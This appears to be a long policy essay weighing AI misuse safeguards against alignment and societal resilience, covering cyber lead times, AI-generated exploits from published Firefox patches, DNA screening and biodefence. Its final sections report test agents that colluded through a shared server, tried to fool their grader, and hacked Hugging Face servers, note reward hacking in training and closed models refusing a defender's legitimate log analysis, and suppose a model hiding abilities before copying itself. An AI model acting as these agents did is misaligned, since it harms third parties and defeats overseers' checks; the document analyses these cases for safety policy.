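Maintainers had therefore patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By 7 June, they had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 6% figure is probably lower because it also covers less serious flaws.

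Both counts come from early in the lead, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. It also acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck, since a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Companies that fix their own code don't have this problem. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public.

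Anthropic estimated that its scans had found nearly 3,900 flaws that experts would confirm as serious. If the 75 patches took about six weeks, maintainers were fixing around 12 a week. At that pace, they would have fixed fewer than 250 by the end of August, when the weights of GLM-5.3 were released. The pace must have risen at some point, since the Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October, but by then attackers already had access to GLM-5.3.

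Even the normal timetable for disclosing software flaws was too long. By convention, someone who finds a flaw in other people's software gives the maintainers 90 days to fix it before making it public. Any flaw reported after 30 May was still within those 90 days at the end of August.

The lead gave defenders enough time to find thousands of flaws but too little to fix most of the serious ones in open-source software, unless patching sped up sharply over the summer. Another month would have helped. But paying people to write and review patches might have helped more than any improvement to a classifier, because there was too little capacity for patching. In June, Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them.

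### Open-weight models catch up

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, about ten weeks after the Mythos announcement. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it matched leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, as Axios reported. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

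In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse its attack log after closed models had refused. This was one of the first prominent uses of GLM-5.2 in a real incident, and it was defensive. The closed models' restrictions held back a defender in the middle of an incident, whereas the lead-time reply assumes that restrictions hold back attackers while defenders get ahead. Such refusals are partly avoidable. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers should not block, although the wide safety margin means that some of these requests will still fail.

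Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its defences. Delangue seems right about defenders like Hugging Face, which has skilled engineers and the hardware to run a large model, and Papadatos seems right about typical hospitals, which have neither and depend on others to fix the software they use.

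Kimi K3 followed in July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios, Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only those two models scored higher than it on ExploitBench.

Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, about a tenth of the 20 weeks between the Mythos announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date. In September, Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller, 320-billion-parameter version. In response, the programmer jyn warned in *a year to fix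 security* that Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, were running out of time. jyn thought AI had made it practical to find and fix flaws across the industry, and that the hard part was getting the fixes to users.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first such model that anyone can download was released less than three months later, and on 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models like Mythos had arrived. One model from one company doesn't quite contradict a prediction about many companies, but the first downloadable model matters most to someone planning a defence.

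### From a published fix to an attack

A fix for a security flaw shows where the flaw is. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so an attacker can read a fix before the update that contains it reaches users. The time between the fix's publication and the update's arrival is called the patch gap. Attackers used to need rare skills and a lot of work to exploit this gap.

AI has removed much of that difficulty. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without help. It also built eight full exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. The longest of these took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic's public models could build some exploits too, but only with their safeguards switched off. So at that point, safeguards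 and restricted access were keeping a useful form of attack from people who lacked the skills to do it themselves.

In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could do this. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker, Ament, Edelman, Barry and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out and asked it to build a malicious web page. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening the page in Firefox was enough to send the attacker a file from the user's computer, and the same access would also let the attacker steal saved passwords.

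Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so the first attack would cost a newcomer far more than $1,000. No provider's safeguards stopped them, though they had described the task as a security exercise. They spent about the same amount on Google Chrome and failed, but they suggest that an attack might succeed with a stronger open-weight model or better instructions.

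When only guarded closed models could do this work cheaply, a slow update wasn't very dangerous. Once attackers could download GLM-5.3, every published fix started a race between those delivering the update and those attacking users who didn't have it yet. A flaw could no longer hurt users who had received the fix by the end of August, but releasing the same fix in October gave attackers a hint about the flaw. Every fix delivered during the lead avoids one of these races, so the large backlog of unpatched flaws makes each month of lead more valuable.

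But lead time only helps defenders fix flaws that already exist. Developers keep writing code with new flaws, so fixes will keep appearing after any lead has ended. At $1,000 per exploit, an attacker who had already built the tools could target every weekly version of Firefox for about $52,000 a year. Chrome also updates weekly, so an exploit for either browser that was ready in two days might still work for up to five more days against people with the latest version.

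The lasting answer is to shorten the patch gap, which helps whichever model the attacker uses. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and get them to users faster. Defenders have another chance to stop an attack when it depends on more than one flaw. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, and the fix, made on 27 October, should make later attacks harder.

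Browsers are a favourable case because they mostly update themselves. As Axios notes, companies often have to test a patch first and shut systems down to install it, and most cyberattacks already exploit known flaws that companies haven't patched.

### The attacks from September

In late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model plan and carry out an attack with ordinary hacking tools. Security teams had built this software to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) identifies Artex as the most prominent framework, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups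 were using Artex. The NCSC named five other frameworks, including PentAGI and RedAmon, and expected the list to keep changing.

The frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy for defenders to detect, but that could change if someone builds a quieter one. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

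The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to the frameworks being widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The mention of open models supports the argument for moving effort to alignment, since attackers are using open-weight models.

The resellers, by contrast, suggest that open-weight models aren't good enough for every attacker. They presumably sell access to closed models that the buyers couldn't get, or didn't want to get, under their own names, and few would pay for this if open-weight models met their needs. In the fixed-capability model, these customers belong to the share s who stay with closed models. A company can look for resold accounts, close them and block dangerous requests that come through them, so open-weight models have not made this misuse work pointless. The NCSC gave no figures for either group, so nobody can work out s from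 its statement.

The attackers also exploited known weaknesses, according to the NCSC, whereas Project Glasswing was looking for unknown ones. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It said AI can find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection to a company's systems in minutes. A model doesn't need to be able to build a browser exploit to do this, so less capable open-weight models may have been enough for many of the attacks. If so, the useful lead had ended before GLM-5.3 came out, and repairing thousands of unknown flaws could do little to prevent these attacks. Defenders could have used the lead to fix old weaknesses, which they could have known about without Mythos.

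Three weeks earlier, officials had given a somewhat different account. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that vendors were finding many more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two accounts are compatible if attackers were mostly exploiting old flaws rather than newly discovered ones. Alternatively, the NCSC may have learned more during November as victims reported attacks.

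The rise extended beyond Britain. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

### Would an open release in April have been worse?

The value of lead time is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if attackers had been able to use Mythos Preview from the start. In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that this difference was small. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, there would have been more attacks but the world would have been "more or less fine".

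A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, including flaws in the software-development platform GitLab, and people began calling the month "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He expected an expensive, turbulent change in how the industry maintains software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for it. He still thought warnings of disaster had been exaggerated, because an exploit is only one step in an attack, and the Firefox attack also needs victims to visit the malicious page. He also thought open models help to balance attack and defence.

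Lambert doesn't account for the defenders' head start in his comparison. When GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla and the other Glasswing partners had been fixing flaws for almost five months. Attackers with a similar model in April would have faced software without those fixes. Limited harm from cyberattacks in September could therefore mean that Mythos-level hacking is less dangerous than people feared, or that the head start gave defenders enough time to prevent worse. The second explanation fits Firefox well, but it is less convincing for other open-source software, which has been patched slowly.

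"Black October" is also hard to interpret. A disclosure often means a defender found the flaw first, so a surge in disclosures can indicate successful defence. Lambert sees the strain on emergency response teams, which the Wall Street Journal had reported, as a sign that the system was working, but it might equally mean that the teams were close to their limit.

A better comparison would need a similar country or industry where attackers got the model in April, and none exists. Comparing the months before and after September doesn't solve the problem, because the attack frameworks, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all spread at about the same time. Victims may also have become more likely to report an attack as AI-assisted once the subject was in the news.

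Investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker used. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for signs of an attack, but someone running GLM-5.3 privately leaves no such records, and the NCSC's public account names frameworks but not the models they used. The attacks that companies find and report will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if most attackers have moved to open ones. Counting those reports would make safeguards on closed models look more important than they are.

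By December, two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The most capable models in AISI's tests have always been closed, so this is probably the start of another lead for closed models over open-weight ones. The NCSC advised organisations to prepare by connecting fewer of their systems to the internet and installing patches within hours.

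## Defences in society against biological and other misuse

The second main reply to the argument for alignment is that safeguards on closed models do work only for a while, but that the freed effort should go into making society harder to hurt (resilience) rather than into alignment. Connecting fewer systems to the internet, for example, protects an organisation whichever model an attacker uses.

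Biology is the hardest case for relying on defences in society. Mozilla can send a fix to most Firefox users within days, but a vaccine against a released virus must first be made, and getting it to everyone takes years.

### Adapting to capabilities that spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make the academic case for the reply. Their 2024 paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. It sorts adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. For a biological weapon, the risk of arrest might deter someone from trying, a supplier might refuse to sell them DNA, and vaccines might limit the outbreak.

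They propose adaptation to supplement controls on AI. One of their examples is loss of control to AI systems that make decisions, so some adaptation would also help with the problem that alignment work addresses.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) starts from open-weight models and reaches a similar position. It argues that, because nobody can recall published weights, developers should publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. It also calls for investment in society's preparedness and warns against waiting for clear evidence of harm, since the model that causes it may already be public by then.

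### From intent to an outbreak

Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to plan it, obtain biological material and equipment, do the laboratory work and release a pathogen, which then has to spread. A model's refusals matter mainly for the planning and advice during the laboratory work, which leaves several steps where other defences can act.

Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change much at the first step. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many feared uses remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

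This is decent evidence that attempts at biological attack will be rare, but weaker evidence that the danger is small, because a single successful attack could start a pandemic. A preference for simple tools might keep a terrorist from attempting months of laboratory work, but it wouldn't keep them from asking a downloaded model for advice, since a model that never refuses is cheap and easy to use. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how an AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen.

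The laboratory work is a real barrier, but nobody knows how much AI lowers it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that companies' tests largely miss two obstacles that sceptics stress: hands-on skill, which people learn only by doing experiments, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They add that expert virologists don't seem to rate hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and that many people already have laboratory access.

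A trial by the research company Active Site tested whether language models lower the skill barrier. In it, 153 people with no biology background did laboratory experiments for eight weeks, and a randomly chosen group could use language models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help people complete the full set of tasks needed to synthesise a virus, though the group with access to them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. The result may not hold for models from late 2026, which are more than a year newer.

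Suppliers can't block propaganda by refusing to sell materials, because the model's output is the finished product. The case for resilience is therefore strongest for harms that need physical materials.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which make the sequence the customer sends. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. It can refuse a suspicious order and report it to the police.

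*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls synthetic DNA the best place to intervene. Its authors and their research partners assessed more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also reveals much more about the customer's intent than a pipette order, and only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. The authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening projects, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

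#### Coverage

Current screening coverage is poor. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so, but screening doesn't guarantee that a supplier will refuse a dangerous order. In one test, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry consortium committed to screening, together shipped enough to reconstruct the virus's genome. Experts disputed the test's methods, but according to IFP, unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

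IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The figures come partly from a model of an attacker who keeps trying suppliers until they succeed, give up or get caught. A stripped-down version shows why coverage matters so much. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and d the chance that a caught order ends the plot. If the attacker picks suppliers at random, the chance that they eventually get the DNA is:

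P = (1 − c × e) / (1 − c × e × (1 − d))

With e at 0.9 and d at 0.5, the attacker succeeds 95% of the time when 10% of suppliers screen, 71% when 50% do and 44% when 80% do. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chances by about 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers them by about 12. Reporting also matters, because if a caught order never ended the plot (d = 0), a persistent attacker would always succeed eventually unless screening were perfect.

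The formula leaves out people whom screening deters from trying. IFP illustrates how strong deterrence can be with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The comparison probably overstates how well DNA screening deters. If 2% of cars have transmitters, someone who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, whereas a bioterrorist may need to succeed only once.

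Deterrence also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, so IFP opposes public lists of those that do. But if researchers are required to buy only from approved suppliers, they have to know which ones are approved. Such a rule makes screening more common, but it also makes it easier to work out who doesn't screen.

#### Cost

Screening is cheap. Free software can compare sequences, so most of the expense comes from checking customers. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 without reducing accuracy. On a $70 order, that cuts the cost of the check from 20% of the price to under 2%.

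British researchers estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 in avoided pandemic losses for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. The benefit depends on the likelihood of a pandemic started with synthetic DNA, which nobody can estimate well. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

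#### Law

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that goes further than earlier US rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas under the 2024 rules suppliers only had to declare that they screened. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

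The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that verified software has not approved.

The policy covers only federally funded research, and a would-be attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. It would stop an attacker only if suppliers applied the same checks to all their customers, which it doesn't require. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so a lot of legitimate demand also falls outside the policy.

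*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarised interviews in which biosecurity experts described further gaps to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said an attacker might split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use and ways of altering a pathogen that don't start from synthetic DNA. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, with no promised funding.

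Congress could close the largest gap by covering every supplier, as bills in both chambers would do. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the Senate bill's supporters. The European Union has proposed binding rules, and New Zealand has a bill before parliament. Britain has voluntary guidance, though The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering legislation.

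Laws in the United States and the EU would not reach most suppliers of gene-length DNA. By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of them, the EU 11% and China 33%. Mandates in the United States and the EU alone would therefore cover 36%, a level that brings little benefit in IFP's model. Adding China would raise coverage to 69%, still short of the target. American rules can also influence some foreign suppliers through trade. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the US market, and IFP knows of a German supplier that upgraded its software because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

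### How long screening will keep working

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that much better screening software and serious customer checks could remove most of the risk from open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He added that these measures would not remove most of the risk once AI could substantially help with research into new weapons.

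The first half of this judgement fits the formula above, in which screening at IFP's target levels stops 56% of attackers before counting deterrence. Existing practice is far from those levels. The US policy includes both of the improvements Greenblatt asked for, but they apply to only part of the US market and not in full until October 2027.

The second half is plausible because software that screens for known dangerous sequences may not recognise a new one, and customer checks do little against a skilled person with a real laboratory. AI tools from around 2023 could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. Developers have since updated the software. When researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way, the proteins didn't reliably keep their function.

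*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test in which researchers cut AI-redesigned sequences into short pieces. Two of four updated programs robustly detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after upgrades. So defenders are keeping up for now, at least if they install the best software.

Sentinel Bio has become more cautious since the IFP guide came out in June. In November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening only gene-length orders was no longer enough, because new methods could assemble genomes from short pieces. They also thought AI agents might have made many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated. They are optimistic about fixing both problems but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped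 working well enough. Sentinel Bio is also starting to work on other points of control, such as contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens.

If Greenblatt is right, screening and safeguards on closed models protect against different things. Screening works best against amateurs who want to copy a known pathogen, and open-weight models may already be able to help them. Safeguards matter most for the newest capabilities, which only closed models have and which would include help with designing new weapons. Better screening would therefore reduce the need for safeguards on older capabilities but would not replace safeguards on the newest ones.

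### After a release

The remaining defences act once a pathogen is spreading. They work against natural epidemics too, so they would be worth having even if nobody ever used AI to build a weapon.

Disease surveillance is meant to detect outbreaks early, for instance by testing sewage or sequencing samples from patients. Outbreaks grow exponentially, so if infections double every three days, detecting one two weeks earlier means about 25 times fewer people have been infected by then. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for, which matters if someone has designed a new one.

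American specialists think the present system is far from this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls US biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threats. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues describe COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in biological monitoring. The value of surveillance also depends on how quickly governments and hospitals act on its warnings.

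Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne germs indoors without anyone having to detect an outbreak or identify the germ first. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, two thirds of them through shared indoor air. Halving that part of the spread would lower the number to about 1.7, so the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly. Stopping it with cleaner air alone would require preventing 90% of the infections that happen through shared indoor air. Someone also has to install and maintain the equipment in each building, and it does nothing against a disease that spreads by touch or through food.

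Vaccines and drugs can end an epidemic, but they take time to develop and distribute. Developers had COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's genome becoming public, which was extremely fast, but IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. AI may speed up the research, but IFP expects approvals and public attitudes to remain bottlenecks. Governments can stockpile vaccines only against pathogens they have anticipated. Masks and other protective equipment work against a wide range of pathogens, so stockpiles of these could protect essential workers until a vaccine is available.

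### A lead of months and defences that take years

Patching software before open-weight models caught up was difficult but at least conceivable. Most biological defences take much longer to build than the lead lasts:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Average lag of open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| US screening policy, from the order to write it until publication | 18 months |
| The same policy, from publication until full force | 11 months |
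| Adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage in low-income countries | more than 2 years |
| IFP's target for screening coverage, set in June 2026 | by 2030 |

Open-weight models may already have caught up with GPT-5 in biology. OpenAI applied its extra biological safeguards to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched the later GPT-5.2 in general capability. Nobody has measured the lag in biology, but if it is similar, people could download a model at GPT-5's level at least 16 months before the US screening policy takes full effect.

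The history of the US policy supports the objection that attackers move faster than institutions. The executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace the screening rules, and they took 18 months. The old rules would have extended screening to sequences of 50 nucleotides in October 2026, and the new policy does so a year later.

But slow defences can still be the better investment, because the danger continues after open-weight models catch up. In the fixed-capability toy model, they catch up after five months, but the danger lasts 36. Once they catch up, attackers do 92 units of harm a month despite the safeguards. A defence that ended the danger one month sooner would avert 92 units, while raising the share of misuse that safeguards block from 80% to 90% would avert 81. A defence that halved the harm from the twelfth month onward would avert 1,104 units, more than the 648 that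 the safeguards avert in total.

The calculation uses invented inputs and leaves out how much work it takes to finish a defence a month earlier. But it shows that a defence can take longer to build than the lead over open-weight models lasts and still be worth more than safeguards, if work starts well before those models catch up.

A second objection is that biology favours the attacker. The genetic material for a virus that cost $300,000 to synthesise in 2002 now costs less than $1,000, while defenders have to protect billions of people. This is a serious problem for vaccines and air filters, but less of one for screening, where a check costing a dollar or so can stop an attack that would cost the world trillions. If attackers get around screening, defenders lose most of this cost advantage and have to rely on the expensive defences.

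### Who pays, and what AI companies could add

The third objection is that no one is responsible for protecting everyone. A DNA supplier that screens orders bears the cost while the whole world shares the benefit, and a competitor that doesn't screen can sell faster and for less. Zakaria and colleagues call this a classic free-rider problem. This is also why responsible suppliers want a law that would make their competitors pay for screening too.

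Governments are the natural ones to pay for most of the other defences, but they don't always act on the risks they recognise. In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a July progress report, ministers wrote that biological risks regularly top the National Risk Register, but DNA screening was still voluntary in the UK.

This neglect is also the best argument for putting more effort into resilience. IFP counts fewer than 50 people working full-time on DNA synthesis security worldwide, and says the field needs five times as many. As far as it can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. Ten more people would expand the field by more than a fifth, and some could take on tasks that nobody is doing. Work on safeguards for closed models is much further along, so ten more people there would probably add less.

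The ten people need not come from an AI company, which could pay other organisations to do the work. But AI companies have advantages in a few areas close to their own work.

A company can test whether an unreleased model helps people get around screening, and warn the makers of screening software months before an open-weight model can give the same help. Monrad and colleagues already cite a report on pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra when they discuss what AI agents mean for screening. That lead is useful here because updating software is one of the few biological defences that can be completed in a few months.

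AI companies can also build screening tools. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A DNA supplier could use the watermark to recognise designs from a particular tool. But like a filter shipped with open weights, a watermark is of little use if an attacker can run a design tool that doesn't add one.

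Customer checks are a closer match to the work safeguards staff already do. An AI company that lets vetted biologists use a less restricted model has to establish who they are, and DNA suppliers need to know who their customers are too. Sentinel Bio is supporting a shared system in which researchers would prove their legitimacy once and use the result with both AI companies and DNA suppliers. Safeguards staff who run these checks at an AI company could therefore do resilience work without leaving their field, whereas most of them would have to learn a new field to work on alignment.

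Political influence may be the companies' largest advantage. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Signing a letter takes almost no staff time, so it doesn't take researchers away from alignment. If the letter helped pass a law, it could do more against biological misuse than another improvement to a classifier, and the law would apply whichever model the customer had used.

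## Whether alignment work keeps its value when open models spread

A DNA screening law works whichever model the customer used. Supporters of moving effort to alignment say that alignment work also keeps its value whatever models other developers publish.

The argument is that when a closed model refuses an attacker, some of the harm happens anyway, because the attacker can switch to another model. But when a company trains its own model not to break into other people's systems unprompted, those break-ins don't move to another model, because nobody wanted them.

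### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of harm that no user asked for. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

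OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had impossible tasks because the specified flaw offered no way in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in the company's runs.

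OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal server. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders on this server, and it used a folder's name to ask for help. Others replied in the same way. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right one. OpenAI's version did not check whether they had used the specified flaw, but they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't. They spent days looking for ways to fool the program, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scoring worked.

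On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and then ran their own code on the servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. A reader commenting on the report's forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, pointed out that at least one agent refused to take part and called the attack malicious.

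The agents would have done the same damage whether or not people could download capable models. There was no malicious user to stop, but METR thinks the classifiers that OpenAI uses against such users would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI had switched the classifiers off to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

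A classifier can protect outsiders from a company's own AI agents as well as from its customers. Open-weight models don't reduce the value of protection from the company's agents. Safeguards engineers could provide it by adapting their classifiers for internal use, although a company still has to switch them off for some tests.

OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied it. The agent was rewarded for this, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

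Either better training or better isolation might have prevented the attack. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The case therefore supports work on misalignment broadly, including security and monitoring as well as the model's aims.

Other companies have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

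### The symmetry objection

If a company prevents ten harms like the Hugging Face break-in, the world has ten fewer, whatever happens with open-weight models. But a single misaligned system might be enough to cause the gravest outcome, a permanent loss of human control. In that case, aligning every closed model might only postpone it. Open-weight models would catch up within the usual few months, someone would publish a poorly aligned one or retrain a well-aligned one to remove its alignment, and the catastrophe would follow. Alignment would then delay harm for about as long as misuse safeguards do.

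*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* makes this objection to closed companies' defences against loss of control. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model, since anyone can download and retrain it.

The loss of control might not require retraining. One commenter on Greenblatt's post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* worries that a misaligned model could hide its abilities during the developer's tests, then start copying itself from one computer to another after the developer publishes the weights.

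A simple calculation shows how much of alignment's value the objection removes. Let c be the chance that a closed model causes the catastrophe, and o the chance that an open-weight model does. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

R = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − o)

Perfectly aligning the closed models reduces c to zero and lowers the total risk by c × (1 − o). Suppose c is 20% (all the numbers here are invented). If o is 10%, alignment removes 18 percentage points of risk. If o is 50%, it removes 10, and if o is 90%, it removes 2. So aligning closed models keeps half its value if open-weight models are as likely as not to cause the catastrophe anyway, and loses nearly all of it only if they are nearly certain to.

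A good safeguard on one model increases the misuse of another, whereas aligning a closed model doesn't make an open-weight model any more likely to go wrong. But this difference doesn't guarantee that alignment keeps its full value.

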